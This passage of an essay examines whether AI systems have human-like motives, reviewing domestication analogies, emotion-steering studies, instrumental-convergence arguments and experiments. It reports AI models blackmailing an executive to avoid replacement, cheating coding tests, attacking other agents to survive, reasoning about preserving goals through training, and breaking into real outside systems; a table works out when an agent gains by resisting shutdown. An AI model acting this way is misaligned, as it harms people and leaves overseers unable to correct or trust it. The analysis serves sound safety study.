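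Researchers disagree about how far breeding protects us. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that testers will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. A simple calculation supports this. If a system fails with probability *p* on each use, the chance of *n* tests in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 10,000 tests without a failure, a developer can therefore be fairly confident only that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model handling 100 million requests a day would fail 30,000 times daily.

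Another of their objections, which Boudry considers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, is that developers select AI for cognitive ability, which might make it harder to control, while farmers select animals for traits like milk yield, which don't. Boudry replies that chess programs now play far better than grandmasters and are as easy to control as ever. That is weak evidence, because a chess program's abilities are limited to the board, and it can't work out who is testing it or why. Boudry and Friederich separately address the worry that an AI could deceive its testers to protect its selfish goals. They argue that such an AI must already have selfish goals, so selection by the testers can't explain where the goals came from. They are right, but the goals could have come from another part of training.

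Another worry is that many different people now select AI models, including hobbyists who modify models with downloadable weights. Boudry thinks this makes a single selfish type less likely, because it resembles traditional farming, in which thousands of breeders with different tastes produced many kinds of dog. But users share some tastes, including one for flattery. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that it flattered them too much. Training on people's approval had unintentionally strengthened a habit that most users like in small doses.

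Domestication is no longer complete, either. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions to do so, and others in which models exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. If the test of domestication is control of reproduction, these copies are a step towards going feral. But natural selection also requires many generations of copies with inherited differences, which these experiments don't show. So far, market selection is closer to breeding than to natural selection. It pushes models towards pleasing people, and models have not yet had the long history of blind competition that produced animal drives.

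### Why similar pressures need not produce similar motives

Developers could try to give AI agents what evolution gave humans by raising them in a simulated Stone Age, with tribes, scarce food and rivals. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the resulting agents would resemble people. They think that even if evolution started again from jellyfish, it would almost certainly not produce human values. Lions also evolved in social groups, but males often kill the cubs of other males.

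Replacing evolution with gradient descent makes a humanlike result even less likely. In their account, our ancestors did better if they seemed to be good friends. A genome is too small to hold a complete guide to faking friendship, and genes that make someone care about their friends have much the same effect with fewer instructions. Honesty may have evolved for a similar reason, because people needed to seem honest before they were clever enough to know when they could safely lie. A network trained by gradient descent can store a huge number of separate conversational patterns, so the shortcut is less necessary. The network could learn what a friend would say in each situation without caring about anyone.

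Like any detailed story about ancestral motives, this account of friendship is a guess, but the general point doesn't depend on it. Many internal arrangements can lead to the same behaviour, and evolution and gradient descent may produce different ones. This is true of virtues as well as vices, so someone who says that AI has no evolved lust for power should also accept that it has no evolved kindness.

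Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same problem with human text. In their view, a network can learn to predict friendly people without becoming friendly, just as people can predict what a drunk will say without getting drunk. This is true of prediction, but developers then train the network to draw on what it learned about how people behave when producing an assistant's words and actions. Those actions can have the same effects even if the network lacks the trait it imitates. If a sober woman steers exactly as a drunk driver would, her car will still end up in a ditch.

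### What human text carries with it

Heylighen uses the psychologist Donald Campbell's term "vicarious selector" to describe how evolution gave animals values. A vicarious selector is an internal mechanism that rejects a bad option before natural selection can. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might otherwise kill it. Heylighen thinks LLMs have no such selectors of their own, but he says they absorb human values from text, and that these values help them focus on what is relevant. If so, an LLM may have second-hand copies of some of the selectors that evolution gave people.

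Several studies have found human-like social biases in LLMs. In 2023 Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield had ChatGPT summarise stories from earlier experiments on people, then summarise its own summaries. Like people, the model tended to keep information that was negative, social, threatening or consistent with stereotypes. Evolutionary psychologists explain people's preference for information about threats by the dangers their ancestors faced, but ChatGPT showed the same preference although it had never been in danger.

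In 2024, Tiancheng Hu and colleagues studied how 77 language models completed sentences that began "We are" or "They are". Nearly all the models that had only been pretrained, and some that had further training, described "we" more favorably than "they". More careful selection of the training text greatly reduced the bias. In another 2024 study, Aadesh Salecha and colleagues gave language models personality questionnaires. When the models answered more questions at once, and so had more evidence that someone was assessing their personality, their answers became more flattering. GPT-4's scores shifted by about 1.2 human standard deviations.

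These results resemble loyalty to a group and concern for one's reputation, but all three studies measured only what models wrote. A model can write warmly about "us" because people write that way, without belonging to any group or wanting one to do well. To find out whether such patterns affect more than a model's writing, researchers have to examine its internal workings and alter them.

### Emotion concepts inside a language model

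A team at Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's own models. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, began with a list of 171 words for emotions, such as "calm", "proud" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics about a character who felt that way, without using the word itself. The researchers recorded the activity inside the network as it processed the stories. For each emotion they then calculated

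emotion vector = (average activity for this emotion) − (average activity across all emotions)

A vector here is a list of numbers that describes a pattern of activity. The researchers also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral text.

To check that the vectors responded to meaning, the researchers varied the dose in a message from a user who felt great after taking some Tylenol (paracetamol) and wanted help getting more. When the dose rose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, which is life-threatening, activity along the "terrified" vector increased, although the user still sounded cheerful. The arrangement of the vectors also resembled how people judge emotions. The main difference between the vectors correlated with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is (0.81), and another difference correlated with ratings of how intense it is (0.66).

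The researchers then added some of a vector to the model's activity, or subtracted it, and watched how the model's behaviour changed. This is called steering, and it has something in common with switching on a mouse's hunger neurons. In one experiment, the model chose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and its choices gave each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating that chess players have. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. A lead of *D* points corresponds to a probability of

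1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

of being the preferred option. If two activities started out level, the model would now choose the "blissful" one about 77 per cent of the time and the "hostile" one about 15 per cent.

They also tested how the vectors affect bad behaviour. In one scenario, the model played an email assistant at an invented company. It learned from emails that another AI would soon replace it, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it tried to blackmail him in 22 per cent of runs. Steering it slightly towards "desperate" raised this to 72 per cent, while steering it equally far away from "desperate", or towards "calm", lowered it to zero. Both "happy" and "sad" made blackmail less likely, so the effect didn't depend only on whether the mood was good or bad. Moderate anger made blackmail more likely, but with strong anger the model tended to tell the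 whole company about the affair, so it could no longer threaten to reveal it.

Another set of coding tasks had no honest solution, so the model had to either admit defeat or cheat the tests. It cheated about 5 per cent of the time when steered most strongly away from "desperate" and about 70 per cent when steered most strongly towards it. In one example that Sofroniew and colleagues describe, the steered model's written reasoning showed no sign of desperation. This complicates the comparison with dog breeding, because a developer who selected models for calm reasoning could easily keep a model like this one.

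The blackmail results come from an early version of the model. The final version usually detected that the scenario was a test, and never blackmailed anyone in it. Steering also puts a network into states it might not reach by itself. But in unsteered runs of six versions of the scenario, fifty of each, the versions with more "desperate" activity generally led to more blackmail. Outside researchers can't repeat the work on the same model, because Anthropic doesn't release its weights. The team does cite earlier studies that found and steered emotion patterns in other models.

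The emotion patterns seem to come mostly from pretraining. The same patterns applied to the assistant, the user and characters in stories, and their activity was broadly similar before and after the model was trained to be an assistant. The later training mainly changed how active they were, raising "brooding" and "gloomy", for instance, and lowering "playful" and "enthusiastic". Recent human evolution has probably done something similar, adjusting the strength of old drives without building new ones.

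Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the research, compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's feelings affect the performance. Neither this account nor the longer one claims that the model feels anything.

### Representing a motive, imitating it and acting on it

Suppose the man who ordered soup writes to his grocery agent that he is starving and that his order is late. The agent can deal with his hunger in three ways, which are easy to confuse:

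- It can *represent* the hunger. Something inside the agent tracks how hungry he is and helps it to predict what he will say next.
- It can *imitate* hunger by replying that it is starving too. The words match the motive, but nothing else in its behaviour has to.
- It can *act on* a motive. If a pattern like "desperate" makes it skip the check on his spending limit, that pattern has changed what it does as well as what it writes.

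Research on social biases is mostly evidence of imitation. The correlations and the Tylenol test are evidence of representation. The steering experiments go further, because changing the representation changed the model's choices, including choices to cheat on code it was actually writing.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, thinks the word "goal" misleads people who worry about AI. An animal's goals are lasting drives that belong to a self and serve its survival, while an AI's are narrow targets that depend on context. He says that LLMs only appear to deceive, just as a chatbot that declares its love only appears to be in love. A moth with deceptive markings doesn't know what it is doing either, but its genes spread if the trick works. In his view, nothing about a deployed LLM stands to gain in that way.

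This is a reasonable way to use the word "interest", but it makes the second half of Absence true almost by definition. If only things that have been through natural selection can have goals, we know without examining an AI that it has none. Absence is more informative as a claim about function, in which case it depends on whether something in the system steadily favours some outcomes over others. Boudry also explains deceptive behaviour in LLMs as the natural continuation of text by people "with all our foibles and inner demons". This supports his case that the behaviour didn't evolve in AI, but it also describes how human motives could affect an AI that nobody bred for them.

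The patterns in Claude still differ greatly from a person's motives. Someone who gets terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude's emotion vectors followed whichever emotion was most relevant to the next few words. They looked for a lasting emotional state but didn't find one. They note that the model might recreate an emotion at each step from earlier text, so it could behave consistently without a lasting state. The vectors also weren't specific to the assistant, whereas a person's hunger is their own even while they read about someone else's.

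The model also has no body to look after. The closest thing to hunger in the study occurred during a long programming session, when activity along the "desperate" vector rose as the model detected that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do. Running short of tokens limits what the model can do, as running short of fuel limits an animal. But hormones signal low fuel to the hypothalamus regardless of what the animal understands, while the model had to read a number and interpret it, probably by drawing on what people have written about running out of time or money.

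### Systems that never saw human writing

AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2018, learned chess, shogi and Go without human games to copy. DeepMind gave it the rules and had it play against itself, scoring 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. After four hours it played chess better than Stockfish, one of the strongest programs of the time. It had no text from which to learn what people feel when they lose, and nothing in its training required it to represent desperation, loyalty or status. Absence, as a claim about human motives, is therefore true of AlphaZero.

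But even AlphaZero has something that functions partly as a motive. Training taught it to estimate its chance of winning from any position, and it uses this estimate to reject bad moves before playing them. The estimate is a vicarious selector, and AlphaZero acquired it through reinforcement learning rather than from ancestors. It directs everything AlphaZero does, but it applies only to chess.

LLMs never evolved, but it doesn't follow that they have nothing like human motives, because they learned from the writing of people who did evolve. Pretraining gives them patterns modelled on human emotions, and at least some of these affect what they choose. Reinforcement learning makes them persist with tasks, and commercial pressure makes them tend to please users. Nobody has found in them a lasting bodily need or an emotion that is theirs alone.

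Keeping human data out of training would remove this source of human-like motives, but the system could still develop selfish ones. The programs in Tierra evolved without any human writing, and some became parasites because nobody controlled which programs could copy themselves.

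## Whether an AI without evolved drives would seek survival or power

Some people think that an AI without evolved drives would not mind being switched off and would have no interest in power. This view is easiest to test on an imaginary machine that learned without human data, as AlphaZero did, but can plan and act in the world.

### Three arguments that AI has no will to survive

In their Scientific American essay, Zador and LeCun define intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and use them in pursuit of a goal. By this definition, intelligence doesn't supply the goal. Natural selection gave animals the goal of survival, but AI never went through natural selection, so Zador and LeCun conclude that it has no survival instinct and therefore no urge to dominate anyone.

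Zador and LeCun think we find it hard to separate intelligence from a drive to dominate because we are primates, whose cleverer ancestors used their intelligence to rise in rank. If we had evolved from elephants, we might associate intelligence with cooperation. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. The females are good evidence that intelligence can exist without a drive to dominate. But Zador and LeCun also assume that an AI without an instinct to dominate would not try to, and people do many things they have no instinct for, such as filing tax returns.

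In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Hawkins compares the neocortex to a map, which can help someone reach any destination but doesn't determine which one they choose. The neocortex might work out that one route to food crosses a field where tigers live, but older parts of the brain produce the fear. A machine copy of the neocortex would therefore have only the goals its designers added. Hawkins thinks designers are unlikely to create a dangerous machine by accident, because it would have to accept their first request, ignore all later ones, and control enough of the world's resources that nobody could stop it.

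Heylighen bases his argument on what living things have to do to stay alive:

1. Events are good or bad only for a system that has to keep working to stay in existence. A cell takes in food, rebuilds its own parts and expels waste, and it dies if this process stops. Biologists call this autopoiesis, or self-production.
2. AI is not such a system. The staff of a data centre keep its electricity and cooling running, and if they failed, the AI would stop without doing anything to save itself.
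3. AI therefore has nothing of its own at stake, and its goals come only from its users.
4. The drive for dominance evolved because organisms competed for resources. Companies select AI for its usefulness, which makes it submissive.

Heylighen's argument goes further than the other two because it implies that programming a machine with goals wouldn't be enough to give it a stake in anything.

### What a copied neocortex would still need

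Byrnes agrees with Hawkins that goals are separate from intelligence, but he doesn't think this makes a machine based on the neocortex safe. Hawkins wants intelligent robots to build a settlement on Mars instead of lying around in the sun. The robots would therefore need something that does the job of the older brain by judging some plans good and others bad.

It is hard to decide what to put in this judge. If it understood the world as well as the copied neocortex did, it would be a second intelligent machine and would need motives of its own. Byrnes therefore expects it to be fairly simple, but a simple judge would have no concept of many things the settlement depends on. Suppose the settlement needs an oxygen machine, the oxygen machine needs a gear, and the gear needs a lubricant. The judge would have to learn to approve of thoughts about the oxygen machine because they lead to the settlement,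 then thoughts about the gear, and then thoughts about the lubricant, without understanding what any of these things are. Byrnes accepts that the judge could instead be a trained neural network, but then somebody would have to choose its training examples.

This arrangement could fail in two ways. First, the engineers' rule might not describe what they want. Byrnes imagines an AI chief executive that is rewarded for a higher share price and finds it easier to tamper with the stock exchange than to run the company well. Second, what the machine learns to value could drift away from the rule. As an example, Byrnes cites Hawkins's own book, which encourages people to use their neocortex to thwart their old brain. He finds it strange that Hawkins does not expect the same from machines.

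Hawkins would also build in safety features, and gives the example of cars that brake automatically to avoid a collision. Byrnes supports such features, but drivers don't usually try to get round their automatic brakes. A more intelligent machine might get round a simple safeguard if its goals gave it a reason to, so it would also have to want the safeguard to work.

An artificial neocortex without goals may well be harmless, but it would be useless. Once somebody added a reward function, the machine's safety would depend on what it learned from that function.

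### Whether a goal requires a body or feelings

Heylighen also concludes that AI cannot feel. To him, a feeling is the experience of events as good or bad for one's own life, so a system with no life to protect can't have feelings. He points out that a chatbot that says one user has upset it will reply to the next user as if nothing had happened, whereas bad news affects a person's hormones, muscles and digestion for hours. He doubts that a robot body would change this, because it is mostly inert material that needs only a charged battery. He accepts that something non-biological might feel one day, but thinks we are far from knowing how to build it.

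The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo has a similar view of what it would take for a machine to care about survival. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), he imagines a robot that loses any skill it doesn't practise but may overheat when it practises. It would constantly have to balance the need to practise against the risk of overheating, so it would not be indifferent to anything it did. If asked to do a job, it might suggest waiting until tomorrow. Such a machine would put its own existence ahead of our goals, which would make it much less useful than today's AI.

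Whether AI can feel is an open question. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state in Claude, which gives Heylighen some support, but philosophers who think feeling depends on how a system processes information would not accept that feeling requires a metabolism.

A goal can guide action without feelings or a body. AlphaZero has nothing at stake in a game of chess, but it gives up pieces to protect its king, and an opponent who didn't expect it to try to win would play badly. If LeDoux is right, people too can avoid danger without feeling afraid. Even if we reserve the word "care" for living things and say that AI doesn't care whether it survives, we still need to know whether it would act to prevent a shutdown.

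Heylighen himself gives an example of such action. He imagines an AI that tries to help a user who is about to be fired by looking for incriminating information to blackmail the user's boss. He treats this as a problem that better training can prevent, but it is also a case of an AI with no stake of its own doing something harmful to serve someone else's goal.

### Survival as a means to an end

Some instrumental goals, such as buying onions to make soup, help with few other goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that others would be useful to almost any advanced AI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 under the name "instrumental convergence". *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) quotes Bostrom's claim that some instrumental goals help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many kinds of intelligent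 agent are likely to pursue them. The paper gives the example of Atari games, in which avoiding death helps a program whether it is trying to finish the game or just to explore it.

The usual list of instrumental goals includes self-preservation, self-improvement and acquiring resources. *Institutional AI* (2026) points out that even an AI that wanted only to calculate digits of pi would have a use for more resources. An agent would also have a reason to keep its goals unchanged. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) explains that an agent's future versions are more likely to achieve a goal if they still have it.

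The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton used the same reasoning when Quanta Magazine asked him whether Claude has a survival instinct. He said that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise it must survive to achieve the goals we gave it. This directly answers Zador and LeCun, because it requires neither instinct nor natural selection. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had made the same point to LeCun in a public argument on Facebook in 2019, using the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. LeCun replied that the robot's reason to stay on would disappear once the coffee arrived, and that only very foolish engineers would leave out safeguards. He was right that a derived goal of survival lasts only as long as the task, but some tasks, such as keeping a cupboard stocked, never end.

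Suppose that the man's grocery agent is certain to get his onions unless he switches it off midway, which has a probability of 0.1. If it allows this, it succeeds with probability 0.9. If it prevents it, it succeeds with probability 1. Let *V* be the value the agent places on success, *q* the probability of being switched off, and *c* the cost it attaches to resisting. Allowing the shutdown is worth (1 − *q*)*V* on average and preventing it is worth *V* − *c*, so the agent does better by resisting whenever

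*qV* > *c*

The choice depends heavily on what else the agent values:

| What the agent values | Allow shutdown | Prevent shutdown | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the onions, worth 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Prevent |
| The onions, with a cost of 0.2 for resisting | 0.9 | 0.8 | Allow |
| The same, but it expects to pay the cost only 30% of the time | 0.9 | 0.94 | Prevent |
| The same certain cost of 0.2, but the onions are worth 10 | 9.0 | 9.8 | Prevent |
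| What the man wants, if he would stop only an order that would cost him 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Allow |

Hawkins asks why anyone would design a machine that accepts one request and ignores the next. As the first row shows, nobody has to design it to ignore the second. If the man is about to change his order from onions to leeks, an agent that wants only onions has no reason to accept the change, because it won't lead to onions.

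The next three rows show that a penalty for resisting can reverse the choice, but that a fixed penalty may be too small when the task matters more or the agent expects to get away with it. The agent in the last row defers without any penalty, because it takes a shutdown as evidence that the order was a mistake. In the 10 per cent of cases where the man would stop the order, completing it would be worth −3, so preventing the shutdown is worth 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their colleagues analysed this kind of agent in 2017. It defers only while it thinks the man is a good judge of what he wants. If it became convinced that he switches computers off at random, it would resist shutdown, like the agent in the first row.

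A goal can give an agent a reason to resist even without an evolved drive, but it doesn't make resistance inevitable. Engineers can't write *c* directly into an LLM. They can penalise resistance during training, but the agent may not learn to value what they intended.

### How strong the tendency is

Instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals, not just the grocery agent's. In 2021 Alexander Turner and his colleagues proved theorems that support it under certain conditions. In a simplified version, an agent can either be switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If we assign values to the four outcomes at random, each is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is better for three-quarters of possible goals. If staying on leads to 99 other outcomes, it is better for 99 per cent of goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*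 similarly defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither theorems like these nor the informal arguments establish a claim strong enough to show that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe by seeking power. They do leave a large gap, because an agent that prefers staying on to being switched off doesn't necessarily prefer ruling the world to carrying out an ordinary task.

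The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow makes a related objection, which *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises. He argues that if an agent's desires are chosen at random, they only bias it towards certain choices, and the size of the bias depends on how we choose them. In the example with four outcomes, suppose training makes being switched off on request the best outcome for half of all likely goals. Staying on would then be better for only three-eighths of goals.

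*The Veto Variable* replies that its own argument doesn't depend on choosing goals at random. For an agent that must keep running to achieve its goal, the possibility that people will override it is a disadvantage whatever the goal is, as in the first row of the table. This seems right, though the paper accepts that the size of the effect is an open question. Gallow himself still finds some bias towards keeping one's desires and towards choices that leave more options open. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), which tests models trained by reinforcement learning, concludes that such criticisms change what evidence is needed but don't remove the concern.

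The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects in Quanta Magazine that people don't behave as instrumental convergence predicts. Someone going to get a cup of coffee doesn't start accumulating all the world's resources or make sure that nobody can stop them. But they do take some money and look before crossing the road, which involves a few resources and a little self-preservation. They stop there because doing more would take effort, upset other people and interfere with their other goals. Mitchell's example therefore counts against the extreme version of the theory but fits the moderate one.

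She also notes that nobody worries that Sora, OpenAI's video generator, will try to avoid being switched off. That may be because Sora makes videos and doesn't carry out plans in the world, so it has little opportunity to protect itself. The theory applies only to systems that can plan and act.

### Whether an AI could plan that far ahead

Heylighen thinks that instrumental convergence requires an impossible kind of intelligence. A chess game has about 60 turns, with about 30 possible moves at each, which gives 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, possible sequences. Real life has far more. An AI trying to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites and software bugs as well as people, and each solution would create new problems. Replacing wood with metal to stop termites, for example, would lead to more rust. Researchers call this explosion of possibilities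 the frame problem.

In his view, living things cope by having many partly conflicting values that direct their attention to what matters, while LLMs cope by choosing plausible next steps based on what people have written. An LLM asked to maximise paperclip production will not suggest using human bodies as raw material, because nothing in its training makes that plausible. An AI that ignored everything except paperclips would lose this guidance and be overwhelmed.

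This is a reasonable objection to the idea of an AI that calculates its way to world domination from a single goal, but it is weaker against the moderate version. Chess programs can't examine 4 × 10^88 sequences either, but they play better than any human by searching a small number of promising moves and using rough estimates of which positions are good. An agent that can't foresee its problems also has more reason to acquire things that are useful in general. People save money partly because they can't list everything that might go wrong. The grocery agent also doesn't need to list every possible obstacle to notice that someone is about to switch it off.

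Heylighen also says that texts are very unlikely to contain plans for murder or theft, but this overlooks crime fiction. In a story about a computer that learns it will be switched off, the plausible next step may well be for the computer to resist, since film-makers and novelists have told that story many times. Reinforcement learning can also strengthen steps that nobody would have written down. His argument about plausibility explains why LLMs usually behave decently, but it doesn't rule out survival-like behaviour.

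### What AI agents have done

An AI system may appear to preserve itself for at least three reasons other than an evolved drive. It may be imitating what people write about such situations, in which case its behaviour should depend on how the situation is described. It may be reasoning that survival would help it complete its task, in which case the behaviour should disappear when survival wouldn't help. Or training may have made it so persistent that it continues when it should stop, even when its survival isn't involved.

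In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put eight LLMs into a simulated world based on the 1990s model Sugarscape. Each agent moved around a 30-by-30 grid, spending one or two units of energy at each step and gaining 50 from each energy source it reached. It could also share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The instructions did not give the agents a goal of surviving, but did state that they would die if their energy ran out.

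In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and nothing to eat. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials and two Gemini models in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials. All the percentages are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests that each model had only six trials.

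GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83 per cent to 17 per cent when one added sentence told the agent it was a player in a simulation game. Masumori and Ikegami interpret this as a sign of a genuine survival instinct, since the model attacked less when it was only a game. But we would also expect the drop if the model were imitating stories, because a story about starvation continues differently from a story about a game. With six trials in each condition, a difference this large would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time. One Gemini model stopped attacking when told it was a game, while the other attacked just as often.

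In another test, they told agents to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. When the route was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. When it crossed a poison zone that the instructions described as deadly, compliance fell to 33 per cent for four models, including GPT-4o, but stayed at 100 per cent for three of the larger ones. The refusals might come from a survival instinct, or from ordinary reasoning that a dead agent can't collect treasure. Agents that complied despite the poison moved about 7 squares north on average, compared with about 14 when the route was safe, so many may have died before reaching the treasure.

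Imitation is the most likely explanation for most of these results. In the first test the agents had no task that survival could help them complete. Agents based on GPT-4o mini also reproduced without being told to, although this served no assigned goal. Masumori and Ikegami themselves suggest that the models learned such behaviour from human writing. Training to complete tasks may have contributed too, because a model that has learned to look for the goal of an exercise could easily conclude that the goal here was to stay alive.

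Hinton's evidence has a similar problem. In a 2025 lecture, he described a chatbot that acted to avoid being replaced, and he said that it really didn't want to be shut down. Quanta Magazine traced the story to a test by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, whose researchers had told the model to achieve its goal at all costs and said that nothing else mattered. The model's behaviour looks more like instrumental reasoning than instinct, possibly with some imitation. Quanta concludes that we have no reason to fear an AI with a will to live unless we tell it to have one. But the researchers in this test told the model to pursue renewable energy, not to survive, and people routinely give AI agents goals, though usually in milder words.

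A more recent case involves an AI's goals rather than its survival. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a Chinese LLM, occasionally reasons about how its actions might change future models through training. For instance, it may reason that behaving badly now could lead training to make such behaviour more likely later. Højmark and Newman, of Apollo Research, did not try to elicit this reasoning, and the tests didn't mention training.

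This resembles the instrumental goal of keeping one's goals unchanged. Højmark and Newman give examples in which the model seems to think it is protecting goals that its developers want, but they warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to protect those. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of reinforcement learning, in which the model learned to think about how its answers would be scored. Imitation could also have contributed, since researchers have published a lot about AIs that try to preserve their goals. The report describes what the model sometimes writes in its reasoning, so it can't establish how strongly these thoughts affect the model's behavior.

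The most serious evidence comes from an assessment Anthropic published in September 2026 of four incidents involving its own models. During security exercises that they had been told were simulations, Claude models broke into the real systems of outside organisations, and one also tried to obtain money it needed for its next step. Anthropic describes two problems: recklessness, meaning that the models kept trying to complete the task even when this could cause harm, and biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

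A drive for survival explains these incidents poorly. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence, and in some cases the models tried to stop the task. The model that looked for money was seeking resources as a means to an end, as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, but on a small scale and only for the exercise. Trained persistence seems the best explanation. Imitation probably matters less, although the models may have treated the exercise as the kind of fictional hacking contest that people write about online.

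But the evidence about training is mixed. Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause of the biased reasoning, which didn't become more common during the reinforcement learning runs it examined. Adding more training on good behaviour did reduce the biased reasoning. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe, so such behaviour appears to be rare.

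### The care that evolution also provided

An AI without an evolved drive to dominate also lacks evolved kindness, which helps restrain people. Someone fetching coffee doesn't push an elderly customer out of the queue, partly because they would feel bad. In the table, this feeling would appear as a penalty, and an agent that wants only onions has no such penalty unless its training supplied one.

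Submissiveness is also not a substitute for care, because a friend who cares about someone is willing to disagree with them even if it annoys them. Heylighen worries that chatbots' tendency to please users has led some vulnerable people further into paranoia or psychosis by agreeing with their beliefs.

Training can produce behaviour that looks like care, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its last energy with another agent. If imitation explains GPT-4o's attacks well, it also explains this sharing well, and neither result is much evidence of what the same model would do when the stakes were real.

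## Whether intelligence depends on evolved drives and instincts

An AI without evolved kindness could still be very clever. Some people doubt that it could be clever in every way, because they think human thought depends on things evolution supplied. They may mean that thinking develops from seeing and moving, that inborn starting points make learning fast, or that emotions guide good decisions. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others.

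Each claim also has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that humans became intelligent this way, and the strong version is that every possible intelligence requires it, so a single intelligent machine that managed without it would refute the strong version. A biologist who had studied only mammals might have concluded that planning requires a neocortex, but ravens plan without one. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, argues that larger models alone will never be generally intelligent, and proposes a test to distinguish the two versions, in which a feature counts as a requirement only if a system without it would fail at some substantial class of tasks. The test is sensible but hard to apply because, as Bakshi says, humans are the only example of general intelligence available for study.

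### Thinking without a body

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that natural selection has been improving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so we do these things too well to notice how hard they are, while abstract reasoning is so recent that we are still bad at it and find it difficult.

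Moravec's paradox is about which skills engineers find hard to build. Concluding that intelligence depends on evolved instincts requires a stronger claim, that a system can't reason well until it can see and move. If that were true, machines could not have become good at mathematics before they could see and move well, but they did.

In October 2025, Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal watched a humanoid robot called Neo take about five minutes to put three things in a dishwasher while a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled it. A month later, the company Physical Intelligence reported that one of its robots had made espresso for 13 hours by itself. Newer robots are presumably better, but neither of these could have walked into an unfamiliar kitchen and made soup. Within a year of these demonstrations, OpenAI's models were solving problems that specialists had failed to solve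 for decades.

One was the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. The conjecture is roughly that waves can focus very sharply but only briefly, so at a typical moment they are much less concentrated than at their peak. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. Yang's *OpenAI Announces Three Major Scientific Breakthroughs* (2026, in Chinese) reports that the model found a proof for every dimension on 18 October 2026 by constructing a new auxiliary equation. A day later OpenAI had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. In December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture with a counterexample that, like the auxiliary equation, no animal has ever seen. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that the counterexample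 is a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure.

AI's mathematical results cannot all be put down to heavy computation rather than intelligence. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that an earlier result, on the equations of fluid motion, took roughly 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars. But on 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that each took about three hours of ordinary computing, at a cost of very roughly $100 to $1,000. Only 21 per cent were counterexamples, the kind of result that a blind search would be most likely to find. The ability also does not depend on a system built specially for mathematics. OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry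 conjecture* attributes another 2026 result, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, to a general-purpose reasoning model.

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) defends a version of the intelligence conclusion that these results test directly. It compares human and machine judgement at seven stages, including perception, motivation and value, and argues that an LLM only follows likely paths from word to word. On this view, larger models produce more plausible text without getting any closer to the truth. But plausibility alone isn't enough to complete a long proof. A model that got each step right 99 per cent of the time would complete a thousand steps without an error only about once in 23,000 attempts (0.99^1000). Quattrociocchi and colleagues could answer that Lean supplies the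 check on truth that the model lacks, and they do allow that outside constraints can help, but the model still has to produce a proof that Lean accepts.

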